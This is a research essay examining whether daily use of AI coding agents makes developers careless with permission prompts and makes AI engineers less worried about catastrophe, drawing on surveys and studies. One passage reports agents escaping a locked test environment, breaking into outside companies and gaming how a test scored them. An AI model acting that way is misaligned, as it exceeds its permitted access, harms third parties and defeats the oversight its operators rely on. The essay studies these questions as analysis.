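In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful with permission prompts over time. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

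Yet 77 per cent said they checked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent when a request was unexpected. Many developers may therefore relax mainly about requests that look harmless. This is a sensible use of limited attention if dangerous requests look dangerous, but a request to run a project's tests looks routine even if one of the tests would erase a folder.

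People may also fail to notice that they have become less careful, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher than a third. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested behaviour directly (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

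The low overall share is a poor guide to ordinary work because the testers used an environment built for the study. They had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed that no command could do real damage. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is more relevant, but it compares different testers, because each saw only one dangerous prompt. Anthropic does not say whether the prompt's position was random. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and they might have missed the command wherever it appeared. Tiredness could also explain part of the fall.

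Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code. This rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, because if 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous and the rest were fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they do not accept everything, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Anthropic published these figures while promoting a feature that replaces most manual approvals, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people review prompts poorly.

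A developer would find it hard to learn from experience that their own checking had become worse. Suppose they are asked to approve 100 requests a day, or 25,000 in a year of 250 working days, and 1 in 10,000 would cause harm. They would see an average of 2.5 harmful requests a year. If they caught 17 per cent of these, they would approve about 2.1 a year, and if they caught 5 per cent, about 2.4. Their catch rate would have fallen by more than two thirds, but they would approve only about 0.3 more harmful requests a year.

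Care in reviewing code also seems to be a poor guide to care with approval prompts. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of everyone else, a difference that chance could easily explain. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar or low-risk action quickly can be reasonable, but 21 per cent of developers often approved even the reading of secrets and other sensitive files without a close look.

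Developers who knew more about the risks were not more careful. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who were not. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also skipped close review more often than others for most kinds of action. Everyone answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether people became less careful before or after they heard of an incident.

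### How experienced users supervise agents

Users of Claude Code can let the agent work without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping), while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

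Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but users who have turned approval off have to interrupt it. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore just replace refusals. Suppose the agent asks for permission three times per turn and people refuse 3 per cent of requests. A user who approves manually would refuse at least one request in about 9 per cent of turns (1 − 0.97³). The share of sessions with approval turned off is about 20 percentage points higher for experienced users, so they would refuse requests in about 2 fewer turns per 100 while interrupting in 4 more. With ten requests per turn, they would refuse requests in about 5 fewer turns per 100, which is more than the increase in interruptions.

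Frequent interruptions are good evidence that users are watching the agent's progress, but weaker evidence that they would notice a dangerous action, because danger is not the most common reason for stepping in. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Wu and colleagues found that 65 per cent of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

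Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It also notes that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they never liked. People who dislike leaving an agent alone may also give up before their 750th session, just as nervous roofers may leave the trade, and this could affect the comparison.

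### Trust in AI tools

Developers' trust in AI tools fell as use spread, according to surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. We might expect trust to rise if regular use made developers think of the tools as safer. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 84 per cent of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76 per cent a year earlier, and 51 per cent of professional developers used them daily. More people distrusted the tools' accuracy (46 per cent) than trusted it (33 per cent), according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Stack Overflow's own analysis put trust at 29 per cent, down from 40 per cent in earlier years.

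The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that distrust was higher among experienced developers, 20 per cent of whom highly distrusted AI tools. Long experience of programming is different from long experience of AI, and these developers may have been more distrustful because they had seen more ways for code to fail.

The surveys also questioned different people each year. Average trust among users can fall when sceptical developers start to use AI at work, even if no one's trust has declined. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which frequent users of AI programming tools trusted them more than other people did. Use may build trust, or people who trust the tools may choose to use them more.

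Developers who distrust AI may still use it carelessly. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 68 per cent of developers were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets such as passwords, but those with greater concerns were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Like Barron and Yechiam's students, a developer may recognise a danger and still take the risk, for example by clicking "allow" without reading the agent's request.

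### Habituation, trust, workload or a change of method

Habituation could explain why some interviewees stopped reading prompts after many similar ones, which Salerno and colleagues compare to the way people get used to repeated security warnings. It could also explain why people detected less late in a session. But none of these studies tested whether people become more careful again after a break. Researchers could check this with the dated reviews that Yu and colleagues analysed. If people approve less often when they return from three weeks away, then get back to their old rate faster than they first reached it, habituation would be a likely cause. Improvements in the agents would give no reason to expect a temporary dip in approvals.

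Developers may also have learned that agents deserve more trust. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 per cent in October 2025 to 19 per cent in April 2026. People also began using the agent for more writing and data analysis, which would lower that share even if the code were no better. Still, trust probably rose at least a little as the agents improved.

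Earned trust does less to explain why developers miss a clearly dangerous command. After 50 harmless prompts, the upper bound on the rate of harmful ones is still about 6 per cent by the rule of three, which is far too high to justify approving the next prompt unread. Developers also get little feedback about some kinds of harm. They will probably notice a deleted folder, but may never learn that an agent sent a password to the wrong server.

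Workload could make developers less thorough even if they were as worried as ever. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described skipping review altogether when work was due in three hours. The median wait for a response from the GitHub reviewers also rose over time, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because a backlog had built up. But a pull request's wait was not clearly linked to whether the reviewer approved it, so the evidence that workload raised approvals is weak.

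A good explanation for the growth in automatic approval is that people have changed how they supervise agents. Half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents set limits on the agent in advance, and 69 per cent interrupted or redirected it while it worked. A developer who has confined an agent to a copy of the project, where it can't damage anything important, has little reason to read every prompt. However, Wu and colleagues found that people who gave agents more freedom used no more safeguards than others and tended to review requests less closely. Only 20 per cent of all the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

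No single explanation covers all the results. Better agents could explain much of the rise in approved code, and a new style of supervision could explain much of the rise in automatic approval. Habituation and tiredness are more convincing explanations for the prompt results, where detection fell within a single session. The table shows how further tests could help tell these explanations apart.

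| Explanation | After three weeks away | When the number of requests halves | When a researcher plants a dangerous request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Checks are closer at first, then decline faster than before | Checks decline more slowly | People miss it more often after many similar requests |
| Earned trust | No change if the agent is the same | No change | People miss it mainly in tasks the agent has done well before |
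| Workload | No change if they are just as busy | Checks become closer at once | Busy people miss it more often, whatever their experience |
| Change of supervision | No change | No change | People may approve it, but their limits on the agent prevent serious harm |

Anthropic's experiment includes a planted request. A more informative version would use developers' own projects, plant the request at a random moment, and replace only the text of the prompt so that nothing dangerous could run. Researchers could repeat it with the same developers over several months, recording how many requests each person had handled that day and what other safeguards were in place.

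## What does the mechanism predict about AI engineers' views of catastrophe?

An engineer who has used a coding agent every day for a year knows more than almost anyone about how it behaves on her own work. She might conclude from its good behavior there that AI will not cause a catastrophe, but that conclusion also covers other people's use of it, failures too rare for her to have seen, and models that nobody has built yet.

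### From one system to AI in general

Suppose an engineer gives an AI agent 50 tasks each working day, or about 12,500 a year, and none of them causes serious harm. By the rule of three, she can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1 in 4,200 tasks like hers will cause serious harm. That helps her decide whether to let the agent edit her project tomorrow. But suppose a million people use the agent as much as she does, and 1 task in a billion leads to a disaster. There would be about 12 or 13 disasters a year, but the chance that one of her own tasks causes one that year would be about 1 in 80,000. Her tasks are also a poor sample of everyone's, because she isn't trying to use the agent to do harm, such as attacking a power grid.

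Replacing the model weakens even the part of her conclusion that her record supports. If she first estimated that 1 task in 100 would cause serious harm, and held that estimate as weakly as the frightened newcomer at the chemical plant held theirs, it should fall to 1 in 12,600 after her safe year. Her company then replaces the model. She is 90 per cent sure that the new model is as safe as the old one, and if it isn't, she would return to her estimate of 1 in 100. Her estimate for the new model should therefore be 0.9 × 1/12,600 + 0.1 × 1/100, or about 1 in 930. This is nearly 14 times her estimate for the old model, and almost all of it comes from the 10 per cent chance that the new model is not as safe.

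She has more reason for doubt if the new model is more capable, since the old one may have been safe only because it lacked the skill to do harm. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A model that cannot find such flaws will never exploit one, so the fact that it hasn't is no evidence of how a model that can find them will behave.

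A series of safe models is better evidence than a series of safe tasks, but there have been few models. If ten models in a row have proved safe and each counts as one trial, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that the next is unsafe is about 26 per cent (from (1 − p)^10 = 0.05). This bound assumes that the next model resembles the last ten.

### Predictions that could fail

The mechanism makes a clearer prediction about AI engineers' views of everyday failures than about their views of catastrophe. Engineers see wrong answers, broken code and occasionally a deleted file, so their worry about these could fade through ordinary habituation. But unlike roofers, who see the edge of the roof every day, they never see the catastrophe. Their worry about human extinction could fade in the same way only if their feelings about the systems they work with carry over to AI in general.

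| Prediction if worry fades through habituation | Result that would count against it | What accurate learning would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers worry less about common failures the longer they use a model | Worry stays level or rises | Worry falls only if the failures prove rarer or milder than expected |
| Worry returns when a new model behaves unexpectedly | Engineers stay as calm as before | Worry rises only if the behaviour is evidence of danger |
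| Worry jumps after an incident, then sinks within weeks | Worry is still high months later, although no new incident has renewed it | Worry stays up until someone fixes the fault or a long safe record builds up |
| Fear fades faster than stated probabilities | Both fall together, or the probabilities fall first | Both fall together |

All four predictions are about how an individual changes over time. Most surveys of AI experts sample different people each time and measure their probability estimates but not their fear, so they test these predictions only indirectly.

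### Surveys of AI researchers and the public

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. The table combines the results of earlier rounds with those of the latest, as reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) by the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The third column gives the year by which respondents thought there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

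| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of such machines by | Median chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The 2016 and 2022 figures, from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, are for a long-run effect that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The later figures are for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

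Researchers almost certainly had more contact with capable AI systems in 2024 than in 2016. If contact simply lowered their sense of catastrophic danger, the median estimate should have fallen, but it stayed level and then doubled. This counts against a strong version of the claim. A weaker version could still be true, because the systems also became far more capable, and rising alarm about them could have masked some calming effect of familiarity.

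The doubling of the median may overstate how much opinion changed. Most people answer in round numbers, and only 51 per cent of the 2024 respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, so a few different answers would have lowered the median. The mean rose much less, from the 16.2 per cent that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023 to 18.3 per cent in 2024. Wording also matters, since one version of the question already had a median of 10 per cent in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

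ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so comparing them is a rough test of whether a surprising model revives worry. Respondents in 2023 expected human-level machines 12 years sooner than those in 2022, but the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe did not change. This is mild evidence against the prediction. However, the 2023 survey took place in October, eleven months after ChatGPT's release (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*), and worry could have risen and fallen again by then.

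The survey also provides little evidence about the people with the most contact. Only about 10 per cent of the researchers invited in 2024 replied. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represented staff at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, because those companies now publish less.

AI experts look calmer than the public in the Pew Research Center's comparison. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found that 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Only 15 per cent of the experts felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51 per cent of the public.

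This is the gap we would expect if familiarity makes people calmer, but several other things could produce it. People who like AI are more likely to make a career of it, and experts may expect to gain from it while other workers expect to lose their jobs. In a separate panel study that Portfolio cites, the public expected less progress than experts in 71 per cent of forecasts, so low expectations of AI do not explain why the experts are calmer. These questions are also not about catastrophe, and someone can expect AI to do good on the whole and still see a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

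Some groups of outsiders can also be far more worried than others. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 per cent. A researcher who used this audience to represent outsiders would conclude that experts were far calmer than outsiders, but its members had chosen to attend and answered a slightly different question.

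Researchers who work most closely with the most capable AI systems are not clearly less worried than others. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at frontier labs that AI's abilities would grow explosively. Working with advanced models may make such growth seem more plausible, or people who already expect it may seek jobs at those labs.

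### Knowing the systems and knowing the arguments

An engineer can know AI systems well without knowing the arguments that they are dangerous, and the two kinds of familiarity may push her views in opposite directions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured something close to both by asking 111 AI experts to rate how well they knew four machine-learning concepts and four AI safety concepts. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as keeping themselves running. Another was scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their human supervisors.

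Only 21 per cent of participants knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The better they knew it, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the others. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning than the rest. Both patterns fit the idea that knowing the arguments about AI risk raises concern, while knowing the technology lowers it.

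The evidence for either effect is thin. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship on AI risk, and they knew the safety terms and worried more than anyone else. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The rounding of these averages suggests that only about 7 safety researchers and 14 people in industry answered. The safety researchers could still produce most of the correlation, despite being so few. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on knowledge of instrumental convergence, and the standard deviation of those scores was 1.2, the correlation would be about −0.18 even with no link among the other participants.

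People in industry and academia differed in the direction that familiarity with the systems would predict, but one group had only 14 people, and the difference is smaller than its standard error. People in industry were slightly less likely than academics to think that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. But worried people may also read more of it, which would produce the same correlation between knowing the literature and being concerned. In a small experiment, he randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to establish an effect, and the results were similar across the four texts. Because the texts were short, longer study could still change people's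 minds.

Field also cites a distinction by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt that helps explain why hands-on work might lower concern without reducing fear. Engineers tend to reason from problems in past and present systems, while people who take a more philosophical approach consider the limiting case of very advanced ones. An engineer who reasons the first way could be as alert as on her first day and still give little thought to a model ten times as capable as today's. To separate this from habituation, a survey would have to record engineers' hours with AI systems, their knowledge of the arguments, and how they think about future models.

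### The breach and the letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the people who build AI had a scare and an occasion to talk about it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how a test scored them and to game it, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

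A week later, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer Willison (2026).

Over a thousand people in daily contact with AI were worried enough to sign, but this is not strong evidence against habituation, because nobody has established how many people could have signed. The signatories would be about 7 per cent of 20,000 eligible people, or about 1 per cent of 100,000. In either case, the majority could still be calm, as habituation predicts.

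There is also no earlier measurement to show whether concern has risen or fallen. The letter was signed by 1,324 insiders who wanted a way to slow down. If 20,000 people could have signed, and 2,000 of them would have signed the same letter in 2024, concern would have fallen by about a third. If only 500 would have signed in 2024, it would have more than doubled. AI staff had signed open letters before, such as the one in South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, but these can't serve as a baseline because a person could want legal protection for critics without wanting a way to slow development.

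Some signatories also risked little by signing. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that the company endorsed it, so an OpenAI engineer who signed was agreeing with her employer. And because the signatories asked only for the means to slow down later, someone who saw little present danger could have signed as a precaution.

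The alarm after the breach is equally ambiguous, because habituation and accurate learning both predict it and differ only over how long it lasts. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) drew on interviews with a dozen employees of AI companies, nine of whom said staff had met to discuss what to do. In it, an investor said that researchers who prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified". In September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", many colleagues shared his fear. But his posts were a new stimulus, so the continued alarm doesn't show that worry about the July breach had lasted.

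A remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, fits the prediction that feeling and stated belief differ. He had written in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", yet he called the July breach the first that he had experienced "viscerally". He apparently held the belief for years before he felt it. This is a single remark from a man with reasons to choose his words, so it illustrates the prediction but does not test it.

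The evidence from 2026 rules out the claim that working on AI always makes people think it is safe. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania reports on interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave roughly even odds and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 per cent, a figure he finds absurdly high. The interviews' organisers acknowledge that they approached people through their own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. All three men know the arguments about AI risk very well, so daily contact with the systems may have calmed them somewhat and still left them more worried than most people.

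Nanda also says he would leave his job if he did not believe that his work directly reduces the risk. Someone who saw only that he keeps going to work might wrongly infer that his fear had faded.

Surveys taken after the breach cannot provide the missing comparison. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40 per cent of 103 AI researchers questioned by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026 wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed. In the AI Impacts survey of 2024, 34 per cent preferred a slower pace. The questions and samples differ, and the Cybernews survey's margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points because of its small sample, so concern may not have changed.

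### Are calm insiders better informed?

Some AI researchers think their colleagues' fears of extinction are speculative, and that people who understand the technology have good reason to be calm. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, says he regretted taking part in an AI Impacts survey because it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism. He also fears that such talk distracts from urgent existing problems. On this view, an engineer who repairs a model's mistakes every day is like the miner who is calm because he knows the rock. Unlike outsiders, who get their idea of AI from films, she has seen the model fail at simple tasks.

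This view is plausible for current systems. An engineer who says that today's agent could not run a power station has probably watched it fail at easier tasks. Her knowledge is a weaker guide to models that do not exist yet. Insiders also disagree. Field contrasts the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, who considers it effectively zero. If hands-on knowledge settled the matter, insiders' estimates should be closer together.

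Insiders' interests also make their opinions harder to interpret. Employees might play down danger because they own shares in their company. But Ghaffary notes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that critics also accuse AI leaders of exaggerating danger to advertise how powerful their products are. Coxon claims that senior researchers moderate their language in the press and express fear in private (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post). If he is right, insiders' public statements make them look calmer than they are, much as a roofer's bravado does.

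Researchers could test the knowledge explanation by asking engineers to predict what the next model will be able to do, then checking the predictions when it arrives. The calm engineers' lack of worry deserves more weight if they predict the model's abilities and failures better than worried engineers do. If new abilities repeatedly surprise them, they are probably relying too much on the model they know.

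### The missing study

To find out whether contact changes AI engineers' views, researchers would have to question the same engineers before and after new models and incidents. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a nearly suitable panel, which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and other fields. Its organisers have since repeated a first-round question about AI's effect on society by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). In the next round they asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Repeating that question would show whether the same experts' estimates rise after an incident and fall back later.

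A study of habituation would also need to record how many hours each engineer spends with each model, how well they know the arguments about AI risk, and how afraid they feel. It should ask about catastrophe separately from failures the engineers see every week, such as broken code. If worry fell only for broken code, the engineers' calm would not have spread to AI in general. About 400 engineers might be enough. If changes in worry, rated on a 0–10 scale, have a standard deviation of 2, the average change among 400 people has a standard error of 0.1, so researchers could detect a fall of about 0.3 points.

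A company could test whether using a new model changes its engineers' worry about catastrophe by giving a randomly chosen half of them access a month before the others. Both halves would read the same news about the model, so any difference in their worry at the end of the month should come from using it. Among the engineers with early access, researchers could then compare those who found that the model behaved as expected with those it had surprised.

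The researchers can't schedule an incident, but monthly questions would record what the engineers thought before one. After an incident, the researchers should question them again within days and then every month, noting what the company has fixed since. They should also keep following engineers who resign, because worried people like Coxon may be the first to leave.
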